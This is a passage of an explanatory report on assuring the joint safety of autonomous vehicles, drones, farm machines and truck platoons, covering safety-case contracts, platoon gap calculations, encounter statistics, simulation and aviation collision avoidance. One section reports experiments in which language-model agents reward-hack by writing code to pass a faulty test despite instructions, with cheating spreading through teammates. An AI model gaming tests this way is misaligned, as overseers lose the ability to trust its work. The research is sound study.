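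Goal-aware RSS adds a destination to the original rules. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes its main example, a car that has to cross several lanes and stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder. The collision rules alone do not ensure that it gets there, since it could stay safe by never changing lanes. Engineers therefore work backwards from the final stop. They calculate what must be true before it, make that the goal of the last lane change, and continue back to the start. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that each step needs a proof that the manoeuvre ends, reaches its goal and avoids collisions throughout. Together, the proofs for each step show that the whole journey succeeds.

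This is a gain for one vehicle, but it does not extend to several vehicles together. If two AVs plan to stop in the last free place on the shoulder, only one can, so at least one of their proofs must rest on a false assumption about the other car.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests suggest that testers can easily make driving software deadlock. In *STCLocker*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated several AVs running the same software and adjusted their routes and starting times so that they would reach the same spot at the same time. To detect a deadlock, they drew an arrow from each stationary car to any car whose predicted path blocked it, and looked for arrows that formed a loop. This separates a true deadlock from an ordinary queue, in which the arrows lead to a car that can still move.

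A search for deadlocks found about 188 in two research systems, compared with 59 for the best alternative method. One of the systems lets its cars communicate, so communication does not reliably prevent deadlocks. These counts do not show how often deadlocks would occur in normal traffic, because the search was designed to provoke them and neither system is a commercial robotaxi.

Small groups of robots can do better. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) presents a controller that detects symmetry between robots before they reach a doorway or crossing and changes their speeds slightly so that one arrives first. It had no collisions and a 100% success rate in both settings. The tests used a few robots that all ran the same controller, so they are weak evidence about streets shared by vehicles from several companies. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*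 (2026) describes guaranteeing safety and liveness without a central controller or fixed priorities as still a challenge, even when the agents can communicate. It also warns of livelock, in which agents keep adjusting their movements but make no progress.

One way around the difficulty is to give a roadside computer authority over the junction. *CoSafe* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) begins with two AVs whose planned paths cross at a junction without signals. If a separate safety system takes over each AV, they avoid the crash but then wait for each other. The roadside computer instead collects the AVs' plans and checks them for four hazards: collisions, ignored stop signals, deadlocks and stalling. It overrides only the AVs whose plans are unsafe, for example by telling one to proceed and the other to yield. The AVs can run different companies' software, which the computer does not need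 to inspect.

In simulations with seven driving systems, having one computer coordinate the AVs at a junction reduced safety violations by 88% on average. This is strong evidence that an overall view of the junction helps, but it does not guarantee safety. The method depends on accurate perception and prediction, and the computer cannot override human drivers. Every AV at the junction also relies on the same machine and radio link. If either fails, the AVs return to their own rules, and two of them may again wait for each other.

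## Joining separate safety cases

A company whose vehicles depend on another company's vehicles can ask for the argument and evidence behind any promise about how those vehicles will behave, and use them in its own safety case. Manufacturers already do this with suppliers, who write the safety argument for a brake or a camera. This is harder when two vehicles only meet on the road, because neither manufacturer can give the other instructions.

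### Modules and the contracts between them

A modular safety case consists of smaller cases, called modules, which can have different authors. Each module has public claims, which other modules may rely on, and assumptions about things outside it. The argument behind a public claim can stay private. A contract matches an assumption in one module with a public claim in another, and records why the claim is strong enough to support the assumption.

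Suppose a supplier claims that its brakes respond within 0.3 seconds and then slow a truck at 5 m/s² or more on a dry road, provided the truck weighs no more than 40 tonnes. The truck's manufacturer claims that the truck can stop from 25 m/s (90 km/h) within 70 metres, provided the brakes perform as the supplier claims. The supplier's claim meets the manufacturer's condition, but only if the truck weighs no more than 40 tonnes. The manufacturer cannot guarantee this because the haulier loads the truck, so the weight limit becomes a condition on how hauliers may use it.

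In an example from Adler and Klaes, an infrared camera can detect workers only if enough body heat gets through their clothes. No other component can ensure this, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what the workers wear.

In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), McGeorge and Glomsrud of DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, propose that contracts also have modules of their own. Their method starts from a diagram of assume-guarantee contracts. For each component, specialists write a module that argues from its assumptions to its guarantee. For each link in the diagram, a separate module argues that what one party offers implies what the other assumes. Their example, an abstract system with three components, has eight modules: one for the system, three for the components and four for the links.

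The separation helps when a part changes. If the truck manufacturer switches to brakes that guarantee 5.5 m/s², the new brakes need a module and the link needs a new argument, but the argument about the truck can stay the same. The separation also lets brake engineers write their module without learning contract theory.

In the SOTIF example, a module for the link would have exposed Company B's false assumption that the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s², because no guarantee from Company A implied that limit.

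McGeorge and Glomsrud advise structuring the safety case to mirror the system's architecture. This is good advice for a ship, which has a designer and drawings, but traffic has neither, so nobody knows which links to draw between two companies' cars.

### Claims that no module owns

A modular case can have a sound argument for every link while the system is still unsafe, if safety depends on a claim about the whole group. For example, the two robotaxi companies' blackout plans relied on the same 900 parking spaces, which were too few for both fleets. The claim that there is room for every car that has to leave the road is about both fleets and the kerb. Neither company can support it with its own evidence, so it appears in neither module. No contract requires it either, so a reviewer who checks every contract will find nothing wrong.

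McGeorge and Glomsrud's approach needs a separate method to show that the contracts are complete, including that they cover how components interact and what behaviour emerges.

Systems that are safe individually are not automatically safe together. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that one member of a cooperating group coordinate the others and take responsibility for the safety of the entire cooperation for as long as it lasts. On a motorway, a small hierarchy would form for each platoon or overtaking manoeuvre and dissolve afterwards.

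This gives the joint claim an owner, provided that the vehicles are explicitly cooperating. Two AVs that each wait for the other at a narrow gap have no agreement to cooperate, and neither is in charge. The remedy therefore works much better for planned cooperation than for chance meetings, unless whoever controls the space takes charge of everyone in it.

### An airspace with its own safety case

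Small drones from many owners may soon share the air above a city. *Interlocking Safety Cases for Unmanned Autonomous Systems in Urban Environments* (Vierhauser, Bayley and colleagues, 2018) splits the safety case between the airspace and the drones. The airspace operator writes an infrastructure case using established hazard analysis methods. The assumptions this case makes about drones are its interlock points, and each drone's developer writes a smaller case with a claim for every point.

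There are three types of interlock point:

- Entry: the infrastructure checks a property once, when the drone arrives. This could be the charge in its battery.
- Monitoring: the infrastructure checks a property throughout the flight or on demand, such as whether the drone reports its position.
- Argument: the property is too complex to measure, perhaps because different drones achieve it with different technology. The developer has to submit a full argument before the drone enters.

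The infrastructure keeps a reputation for each drone. If a drone fails to report its position consistently, its reputation falls, and the infrastructure can keep other drones further away from it, order it to leave, or refuse it entry next time.

The third type is the weak point, because the hardest properties get the least checking before a flight. The software does not analyse the submitted arguments. They stay on file so that investigators can examine them after an incident and hold the operator to account.

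The full study, *Interlocking Safety Cases for Unmanned Autonomous Systems in Shared Airspaces* (Vierhauser, Bayley and colleagues, 2019), evaluated the idea by writing infrastructure cases for two drone systems, simulating the process from end to end, and flying physical drones outdoors. It concludes that interlocking cases can be effective for identifying, specifying and monitoring safety constraints on drones in a controlled airspace. This is reasonable evidence that the scheme can work technically. But the same team wrote both the infrastructure cases and the sample drone cases, so the study does not show how well the points would fit together if unrelated companies wrote the drone cases.

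Writing a safety case for every drone would also be a lot of work, so *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (2025) proposes safety cases for whole families of drones. In its approach, vetting for the airspace covers the operator as well as the drone, since human errors contribute to many incidents.

A city could use the same design to take responsibility for the claim about parking. It might allot 500 of the 900 spaces to the first robotaxi company and 400 to the second. The first company, which planned to keep 150 cars driving in a blackout and park the rest, could then have no more than 650 on the road at any time. The company would have to prove continuously that it was within this limit, as a drone does with its position. The design depends on the power to refuse entry, which an airspace controller has and a city may not. After the gridlock of July 2026, San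 Francisco's mayor had to ask the state for tighter rules.

### Certificates that machines exchange

A field has no controller, but farm machinery also comes from many manufacturers, which causes a similar problem. A modern baler can control the tractor that pulls it, setting the speed and steering to suit the rows of cut hay and stopping the tractor whenever a bale is ready to drop. Nobody could analyse every possible pairing in advance, and Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021) report in *WAP* that the products on the market worked only for particular pairs of tractor and baler that their manufacturers had analysed together.

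Their alternative is the conditional safety certificate, or ConSert. It contains several possible guarantees, from strongest to weakest. Each guarantee depends on demands that other machines have to meet and on "runtime evidence", the result of any yes-or-no check that a machine can make during operation. Safety experts or an authorized body check the argument behind the certificate by hand during development. The machines then match guarantees to demands in the field.

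In the baler example, one hazard is that the tractor sets off by itself while somebody is standing nearby. Near houses, where bystanders are common, the risk calls for integrity level d on the agricultural scale. Elsewhere, the less demanding level c is enough. When the farmer connects the machines, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The tractor and any extra sensors, which depend on no other machine, work out what they can guarantee and report it to the baler.
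2. If the reports support level d, the baler offers full automation everywhere.
3. If they support only level c, it offers full automation only where satellite positioning and a map show that no houses are near.
4. Otherwise it offers a basic mode, without automatic steering or setting off from a standstill.

In the example, the manufacturers have agreed that the company that makes the baling application is responsible for the whole combination, including the joint claim. That company analyses the hazards of the tractor, baler and sensors together, then sets a demand or a check for every cause outside its own product. Without that agreement, the certificates would still match, but nobody would have looked for hazards arising from the combination.

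A ConSert also covers only the variants that its authors foresaw. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) argues that exchanging guarantees is not enough to assure systems that connect during operation. It proposes that machines carry their whole assurance case in a form that software can evaluate.

### A platoon of two makes

Two trucks from different manufacturers drive at 25 m/s. The leader can brake at 6 m/s² and the follower at 5 m/s². The leader announces by radio when it brakes, and the follower responds 0.3 seconds later. If the follower does not accelerate during the delay, the RSS formula gives the gap it needs:

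gap = 25 × 0.3 + 25²/(2 × 5) − 25²/(2 × 6) = 7.5 + 62.5 − 52.1 ≈ 18 m

Now the haulier puts a heavier load on the follower, which cuts its braking to 4.5 m/s². The required gap rises to about 25 metres. If the follower stays 18 metres behind and the leader makes an emergency stop, the follower hits the leader at about 27 km/h. A certificate with a fixed braking figure of 5 m/s² would be false for this journey, so the figure has to depend on the load, for example through a weight sensor on the axles.

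The leader's load matters too. If the leader has dropped off its cargo and can now brake at 7 m/s², the gap also has to grow to 25 metres, although the follower hasn't changed. A leader that can brake harder makes the platoon more dangerous if the gap stays the same. Each truck therefore needs the other's current figures, updated whenever either load changes.

| What the follower knows | Leader's braking (m/s²) | Follower's braking (m/s²) | Delay (s) | Gap needed (m) |
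|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both certificates, normal load | 6 | 5 | 0.3 | 18 |
| Both certificates, follower heavily loaded | 6 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 25 |
| Both certificates, leader empty | 7 | 5 | 0.3 | 25 |
| Both certificates, but the radio has failed | 6 | 5 | 1.0 | 35 |
| Nothing about the leader, and no radio | 8 (assumed) | 5 | 1.0 | 48 |

The last two rows differ by 13 metres, which is the benefit of knowing how hard the leader can brake. *Engineering a sustainable world by enhancing the scope of systems of systems* (2024) describes the same exchange between trucks. The leader reports its braking capability, so the follower does not have to assume that the leader has the best possible brakes.

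A truck that keeps 18 metres from a certified vehicle is as safe from this collision as one that keeps 48 metres from an unknown vehicle, so the certificate shortens the gap without improving safety. Schneider, Reich and colleagues say the main goal of their approach is better performance, since systems no longer have to plan for the worst case. The joint claim is more important for safety in the case of parking spaces during a blackout, because no company can protect itself just by being cautious.

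The table also does not cover the change from one row to another. If the radio fails while the gap is 18 metres, the follower immediately needs a gap of 35 metres. Driving 2 m/s slower than the leader, it takes almost nine seconds to fall back that far, and until then a hard stop by the leader can cause a collision. The certificate for 18 metres therefore needs another condition, for example that the leader also detects the failure and avoids hard braking for ten seconds. The leader cannot meet that condition if it has to brake hard for a child who runs into the road.

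The order of the trucks matters more than any of these figures. If the two normally loaded trucks swap places, the one with weaker brakes leads, and the one behind closes in by only about 1.4 metres before its better brakes take effect. But the claim that the truck with the weakest brakes leads is about the platoon and appears in neither truck's certificate, so somebody has to be in charge of forming the platoon.

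### What real platoon projects covered

In the early 1990s, researchers in California's PATH programme drew fault trees for a proposed automated freeway that never opened to the public. Cars would have travelled in platoons, and a single design covered both the cars and the road, so hazards between cars were within its scope from the start.

The European project SafeCOP worked on platoons whose members come from different manufacturers. Medawar, Scholle and Šljivo, in *Cooperative Safety Critical CPS Platooning in SafeCOP*, distinguish strong contracts, which must always hold, from weak ones, which apply in particular situations. The strong contract requires each truck to send its speed, position and acceleration, and to have a maximum braking rate between 5 and 8 m/s². The weak contracts set a minimum gap according to the quality of the data:

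| State of the data | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| Up to three messages late or missing in a second | 5 m |
| Three to six late or missing | 10 m |
| More than six, so the truck uses its own sensors | 20 m |
| Its own sensors also become unreliable | 30 m |

A program called the runtime manager checks the contracts while the trucks drive. It logs each violation, and the log goes back into the safety case as evidence for or against the claim that the contracts are complete.

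A calculation shows why such evidence is necessary. At 25 m/s, a truck that brakes at 5 m/s² needs a gap of 23 metres behind one that brakes at 8 m/s², even if it responds instantly. Both trucks satisfy the strong contract, but the minimum of 5 metres is far too short for them, so the software would have to lengthen it. Medawar and colleagues call such a contract "inherently incomplete" because it depends on the weather, the road and the physical properties of unknown vehicles. They report initial results but no certified system.

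ENSEMBLE, a later European project, got further. In September 2021, trucks from seven manufacturers drove in a coordinated platoon in Barcelona, according to TNO's *Safer European roads thanks to breakthrough in truck platooning* (2021). The project defined two functions. With the support function, every truck has an attentive driver and keeps a gap of at least 1.4 seconds. With the autonomous function, only the first truck has a driver, and the gap can shrink to 0.3 seconds.

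Pezzano, Dhurjati and colleagues (2022), in *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept*, analysed both functions under ISO 26262:

| | Support function | Autonomous function |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of malfunction and situation | 43 | 208 |
| Safety goals | 1 (ASIL B) | 16 (10 at ASIL D, 4 at B, 2 at A) |
| Status | Built and demonstrated | Defined on paper only |

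The one safety goal for the support function protects traffic outside the platoon. If the last truck brakes for no reason, a car close behind may run into it. For the demonstration, the team put a warning on the back of the trucks and had a test vehicle follow the platoon. These precautions were sensible for one day, but hauliers would not send an escort behind every platoon in regular service.

Other ratings apply only to the demonstration. The team assumed expert drivers who respond within 1.8 seconds, a drive of about three hours, and no steep hills or extreme weather. It also assumed that every truck can brake at 5 m/s² or more, the legal minimum in a European brake inspection. The analysis would therefore not cover the heavily loaded follower in the worked example, which can brake at only 4.5 m/s².

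For the autonomous function, the team treated each following truck as responsible for its own safety and considered one independent malfunction at a time. It also assumed that humans drive all the vehicles around the platoon. The analysis therefore covers many hazards between trucks, but not an encounter with another company's AV. A 0.3-second gap is 7.5 metres at 25 m/s. With a 0.3-second delay, this is enough only if no truck brakes harder than the one behind it.

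ENSEMBLE also carried out a SOTIF analysis and wrote a safety case, but the case covered only testing and demonstrating the support function, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. The autonomous function does not fit current European law. The US road-safety agency NHTSA analysed two platooning concepts for heavy trucks under ISO 26262 and SOTIF. None of these projects certified a platoon for ordinary service.

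Money is part of the reason. The support function saves no fuel, because trucks already drive about as close together without it. According to ENSEMBLE's *Multibrand Truck Platooning* (2022), fleet owners have a direct business case only for the autonomous function, mainly because it would reduce driver costs. But the project could show only the support function to be safe enough for a demonstration.

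### Trust, secrecy and strangers

Joining safety cases means relying on another company's claims. Monitoring helps with some of them. For example, an airspace controller notices quickly when a drone stops reporting its position. But if a leading truck can brake harder than its certificate states, the following truck can detect this only when the leader brakes that hard, which is too late.

Such a claim needs either an independent check beforehand or a physical limit. Pezzano and colleagues assume such a limit: the braking system rejects any request from the platooning software for more than 3.5 m/s². But a driver or an automatic emergency brake can still brake harder, so a leader's certificate should state the hardest braking the truck can produce by any means.

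Trade secrecy may not be much of an obstacle, because a follower needs only a few numbers. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues want certificates to be able to omit detail to protect a manufacturer's intellectual property. But the missing detail can matter. Suppose the manufacturer measured the leader's braking limit as 6 m/s² on a wet road, and the truck reaches 7 m/s² on a dry one. A follower that receives only the lower figure will drive too close on the dry road. The body that issues the certificate has to see the full argument, even if competitors do not.

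*Aggregated Zero-knowledge Proof and Blockchain-Empowered Authentication for Autonomous Truck Platooning* (2023) warns that haulage companies may not join mixed platoons if competitors could reconstruct their logistics from the data. It proposes a way for trucks to verify one another while protecting their owners' privacy.

This type of verification stops an impostor from joining, but a genuine truck can still send a false number, for instance because of a faulty weight sensor. If a leader that brakes at 6 m/s² reports 5, the follower will calculate that a 7.5-metre gap is enough, and in an emergency stop it will hit the leader at about 15 km/h. A digital signature on the message would not prevent this. The follower could add a margin for errors, but this would lengthen the gap and reduce the benefit of the exchange.

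The hardest objection to answer is that some vehicles never join. The drone scheme can turn away a drone without a valid case, and a farmer can decide not to connect a machine, but a motorway has to admit every legal car. ENSEMBLE found that other drivers merge into long platoons near motorway entries, so its system widens the gap when it detects a merging vehicle. CORDIS still advises either avoiding long platoons there or leaving larger gaps between the trucks.

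When a 4-metre car moves into the middle of an 18-metre gap, it leaves about 7 metres on each side. Because the car has sent no certificate, the truck behind it needs a gap of 48 metres (last row of the table). If the truck drives 2 m/s slower than the car, it takes about 20 seconds to open that gap, and no certificate in the platoon covers the car during that time.

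## Evidence from simulation, trials and road miles

A truck that meets a car that has no certificate has to rely on evidence about how such meetings usually turn out. The simplest evidence is a long record of driving without collisions. For meetings between two AVs, this record is much shorter than a fleet's total mileage suggests, because AVs are still rare and seldom meet.

### How often two AVs meet

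If AVs make up a share p of traffic and are spread through it at random, a fraction p² of encounters are between two AVs. At a share of 1%, 100 million AV miles are part of 10 billion miles of traffic. If each vehicle comes up behind one other vehicle per mile, that traffic produces 10 billion encounters, of which one in 10,000, or one million, are between two AVs.

Suppose none of the million encounters ends in a collision. If the true rate is r collisions per encounter, the chance of no collisions in n encounters is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn reaches 3. The rate is therefore at most 3 per million encounters, with 95% confidence.

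This limit becomes less reassuring as the AV share rises:

| AV share | AV–AV encounters per 100 million AV miles | Collisions at 3 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 3 |
| 5% | 5 million | 15 |
| 10% | 10 million | 30 |
| 30% | 30 million | 90 |

The true number of collisions may be zero, but a safety case that relies on the record cannot rule out 90. Lowering the limit at a 30% share from 90 to 3 would take 30 million encounters without a collision, which means 3 billion AV miles at a 1% share. A fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would need more than 14 years to cover that distance.

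Increasing the share in steps is more practical. If the share doubles after 100 million AV miles without such a collision, the record supports an upper limit of 6 in the next 100 million. Five doublings take the share from 1% to 32%. Hazards that involve three or more AVs require smaller steps, because exposure to them rises faster with the share. Counting encounters does not help with overload, because a backlog depends on how many cars need assistance at once.

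In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) defends an older calculation which, like Mobileye's estimate of 30 billion miles, implied that proving safety statistically would take an unrealistic amount of test driving. Philip Koopman had called the paper containing that calculation dated. Waymo's crash record now covers far more miles than anyone had in 2016, so Koopman's objection has some merit for crashes in general. It is much weaker for crashes between two AVs, because only a small part of those miles could have produced one.

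### Clustering and different makers

AVs do not really spread at random. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* describes their arrangement in a lane with a clustering intensity O, which is 0 for random mixing and 1 when vehicles of the same type all stay together. The share of neighbouring pairs in which both vehicles are AVs is then

p² + O·p(1 − p)

At an AV share of 1% and a clustering intensity of 0.2, the vehicle ahead of an AV is another AV in about 21% of cases instead of 1%. The 100 million AV miles then contain almost 21 million AV–AV encounters. If none ends in a collision, the upper limit on the collision rate falls to 0.14 per million encounters. At a 30% share with the same clustering, that limit corresponds to about 6 collisions per 100 million AV miles instead of 90.

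Clustering therefore improves the evidence, provided that the company measures it. A company that assumes an intensity of 0.2 when the true value is 0 overstates its experience by a factor of 21. The extra encounters may also be less relevant, because cars that meet near their own fleet's depot are slow and run the same software. Even a million such encounters provide little evidence about how cars of two different makes interact on a fast road.

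With several manufacturers, there is again less evidence for each kind of encounter. If five companies have equal fleets that mix at random, only 80,000 of their million encounters are between any particular two companies. If none of those ends in a collision, the limit for that pair is 37.5 per million. At an AV share of 30%, the two companies' cars would meet 2.4 million times per 100 million AV miles, so each pair's record, taken alone, is still consistent with up to 90 collisions over that distance. Clustering by company reduces the evidence further, because cars from different companies then meet less often.

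### Replaying logs and simulating reactions

A simulator can produce millions of rare encounters, but the results depend on what the other vehicles do when the AV under test departs from the recording. In log replay, the method that takes the least effort, the simulator puts the AV into a recorded scene and everyone else repeats their recorded movements, whatever the AV does.

Suppose a human driver in the recording goes first at a narrow gap. If the AV waits, the recorded car drives through and the test ends well. Replay cannot show the two vehicles waiting for each other, because the recorded car always goes. Replay can also produce false collisions. If the AV brakes earlier than the vehicle it replaces, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits it, although a real driver would have slowed down.

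In a closed-loop simulation, the vehicles react to one another at every step. A company can put a copy of its own software on each side of the gap and watch both copies wait. It can then vary the arrival times and add cars behind. Because the second AV runs the real software, the company does not have to model that AV's decisions, but it still needs models of human drivers and rivals' AVs, which are harder to check.

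Engineers can check a model at three levels. For a single vehicle, they give the model the recorded movements of the car ahead and compare its response with the real follower's. For a population, they compare the spread of gaps and reactions across many drivers. For traffic, they compare the waves, queues and standstills that form when the simulated vehicles interact. The third check matters most for interaction hazards because small errors compound from one car to the next. If each simulated car passes on 98% of a speed swing and each real car passes on 102%, the swing shrinks by almost half over 30 simulated cars but grows by 81% over 30 real ones.

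*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* shows how far current data can support such a model. The researchers cut recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles into four-second segments and fitted a standard car-following model separately for each combination of human and AV as leader and follower. The fitting used the leader's recorded speed, so an error in one car could not affect the next. In the later traffic simulations, each car responded to a simulated leader, so errors could build up.

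The fitted model reproduced short stretches of driving and the observed spread of behaviour, which covers the first two levels. But the cars in the earlier worked example amplified only swings that lasted longer than about 14 seconds, and a four-second segment covers less than a third of such a swing. The study also leaves out lane changes. No public road yet has enough AVs to check the model's predictions for half-automated traffic.

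Collisions are rare even in simulation, so researchers often count conflicts, close encounters that would end in a crash if nobody reacted. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact* (2026), a study of an attack on the radio links between vehicles, counts rear-end conflicts per 1,000 vehicle-seconds, so that a run does not look more dangerous just because it has more vehicles. It also compares runs with and without the attack, keeping the roads, traffic demand and driver temperaments the same. A developer could test for an interaction hazard the same way, by running identical traffic with one AV and then with two.

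### Mixed traffic at different AV shares

Recent studies give little support for the idea that safety changes steadily with the share of AVs in traffic, so a developer has little basis for testing at two shares and estimating the rest.

*Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) reports a simulation of connected AVs at a junction. Safety violations were 9.3% lower than the baseline when these vehicles made up 20% of traffic, and 13.0% lower at 40%. The averages at 40% and 60% differed by only 114 violations, while the results at 40% varied by about 1,570 from run to run, so the simulation cannot show whether the benefit levels off or which of the two shares is safer.

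*Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the share of robot vehicles, the road layout and the amount of traffic across a network of 14 junctions. Collision rates were generally lower with less traffic, fewer left turns and, more surprisingly, fewer traffic lights. In this simulation, the robot vehicles control the junctions without lights, so the last result reflects their trained behaviour and doesn't justify switching off real signals. However, it does show that a collision rate for a given share of robot vehicles can't be interpreted without a description of the junctions.

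*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) reports 241 simulator drives by 63 people among automated trucks. It found no effect of the share of automated trucks on the rate of rear-end conflicts, which ranged from 2.9 to 3.4 per 100 km (p = 0.98). The lane layout may have mattered more, with 1.5 conflicts per 100 km in the best layout and 4.9 in the worst, but the evidence was borderline. These conflicts were between the participant and the vehicle ahead, so the result is about how people respond to automated trucks, not how the trucks respond to each other.

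In the clustering study, AVs lowered traffic flow at 10 m/s but raised it at 20 and 30 m/s. In most conditions they also amplified slow disturbances more than human drivers did, and the amplification grew when the AVs were next to each other. Two roads with the same share of AVs could therefore differ in stability, depending on whether the AVs drive in groups.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026), for example, measured road capacity at AV shares from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, but a road can carry more cars while becoming more dangerous. The AVs also run different software in every study, most of it written by researchers. A manufacturer would have to repeat the experiment with its own software, at several AV shares and degrees of clustering, before using the results in a safety case.

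### Safety limits for a swarm of robots

A simulation needs a pass mark before it can support a claim. *AERoS* (2023), an assurance process for robot swarms, includes limits on what the whole group may do. Its example is a public cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 visitors, where robots collect, store and return jackets. Each robot communicates only with nearby robots, and no central program directs the swarm.

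The process has six stages. The developers define the scope, write safety requirements for the swarm, specify the data and test conditions, design the robots' behaviour, verify it, and test the swarm where it will operate. At each stage they fill in part of an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, and the parts together form the safety case. If a test fails, they return to an earlier stage.

Several requirements apply to the group:

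- No more than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area at once. A robot counts as standing still if it has not moved for 10 seconds.
- Every robot outside that area must move at least once every 100 seconds.
- No more than five robots may ask a trained human for help at once.
- If 10% of the robots lose all communication, the number standing still may rise by no more than 10%.

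These limits address blocking and overload directly. A 10% limit on the invented fleet of 800 robotaxis would allow 80 cars to be stationary at once, but the blackout left 600 stationary. The limit on requests for help keeps the queue short, but the sixth robot to need help still has a problem it cannot solve. If it waits, it counts towards the 10%, so the developers have to test both limits together.

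A percentage also doesn't show where the robots are. In a swarm of 100, ten robots could stand in front of a fire exit for over a minute without violating the first two requirements. *AERoS* lists blocked paths as a hazard, so a real cloakroom would need an additional limit for exits.

The evidence for the requirements is modest. A safety engineer reviewed them, and the team checked all but one in a simulation of a 4-by-4-metre laboratory, which is far smaller than a cloakroom for 10,000 people. *AERoS* has developers record the differences they expect between tests and real use, but it does not yet include a complete worked example. It also assumes that one team designs the whole swarm, which is true of a robotaxi fleet but not of all the traffic on a street.

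### When testing one agent alone misleads

Experiments on software agents show that a test of a single agent can poorly predict its behaviour in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial language models. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the faulty test.

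When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they saw in a shared record that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. Testing the agents alone or among well-behaved teammates would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without. An AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats it judged, but about a third of the agents who saw one of these cheats still copied it. Warnings from honest agents worked better than the reviewer's rejections and kept cheating in the networks at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

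The group was only one cause of the cheating. In one experiment, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when given that sentence. The models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

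The percentages do not apply to vehicles. All the tasks were programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the agents could read what their teammates had done and whether it had worked. A car at a junction receives no such record. A similar effect could occur in cars, but more slowly, through training. If some AVs roll through stop signs without crashing, and their company trains the next version on drives that ended well, the whole fleet may learn to do the same.

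The design of the experiment is the part that carries over to AVs. An agent's behaviour can depend on what the others do, so a developer should test an AV among other AVs, including some that behave badly, and change one thing at a time. Vaid's comparison of models also gives reason not to assume that one manufacturer's results hold for another's cars.

### How aviation measures joint behaviour

Aviation has had to produce evidence of this kind for decades. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft. If a collision is imminent, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb, descend or adjust their vertical speed. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organization, describes such systems as a last resort that works independently of air traffic control.

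Two aircraft that chose their advisories separately could both climb. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how the designers prevented this. Each aircraft's transponder has its own address number, which provides the shared tie-break that the two robots at the doorway lacked. The aircraft with the lower number chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb", and the other has to pick a compatible advisory.

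To test the system, researchers build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. They extract real encounters from radar data, then fit one distribution to how encounters begin and another to how the aircraft's movements change from moment to moment. They sample from both to generate new, realistic encounters. In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) used a model built from 393,077 encounters in 24 million flight hours over the United States to simulate 500,000 encounters with different equipment and pilot responses.

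Testers can simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then correct for this with weights, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose two AVs meet at a narrow gap in one of every 100,000 encounters. A million random simulations would include about ten such meetings. If the tester sets half of the simulations at narrow gaps, there will be 500,000, and each will count as 1/50,000 of an encounter in the final estimate. The weights will be wrong unless the tester knows how often AVs meet at narrow gaps on real roads.

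The result is a risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near-collision means two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Katz and colleagues say that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

Espindle and colleagues also separated near-collisions that the system failed to prevent from those that it induced, which would not have happened without it. Their risk ratios for version 7.1 correspond to these approximate numbers per million encounters:

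| Situation | Risk ratio | Near-collisions without TCAS | With TCAS | Of these, induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews follow their advisories | 1.59% | 3,100 | 49 | 10 |
| One crew ignores its advisory | 9.61% | 3,100 | 298 | 132 |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.29% | 3,200 | 393 | Not reported |

The system prevents most near-collisions in every row. But when one crew ignores its advisory, induced near-collisions become about 14 times as common, because the other aircraft manoeuvres as if both will comply.

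The same system also performs differently in different traffic. In an earlier study of the main change in version 7.1, a European encounter model gave a risk ratio of 20.2% when one crew did not respond, twice the American figure. Aircraft in the European encounters were climbing or descending more often, which makes their future height harder to predict. But American aircraft came close to each other seven times as often per flight hour, so they had nearly four times as many near-collisions per hour in this situation, despite the lower risk ratio. A safety case that gives a risk ratio should therefore also give the encounter rate.

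The choice of model can decide whether a system passes. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) gives the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) targets as 18% against aircraft without a collision avoidance system and 4% against those with one. Against aircraft without one, the American model gives a ratio of 12.29%, which is below the target, but the European model gives 22.1%, which is above it.

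### The Überlingen collision

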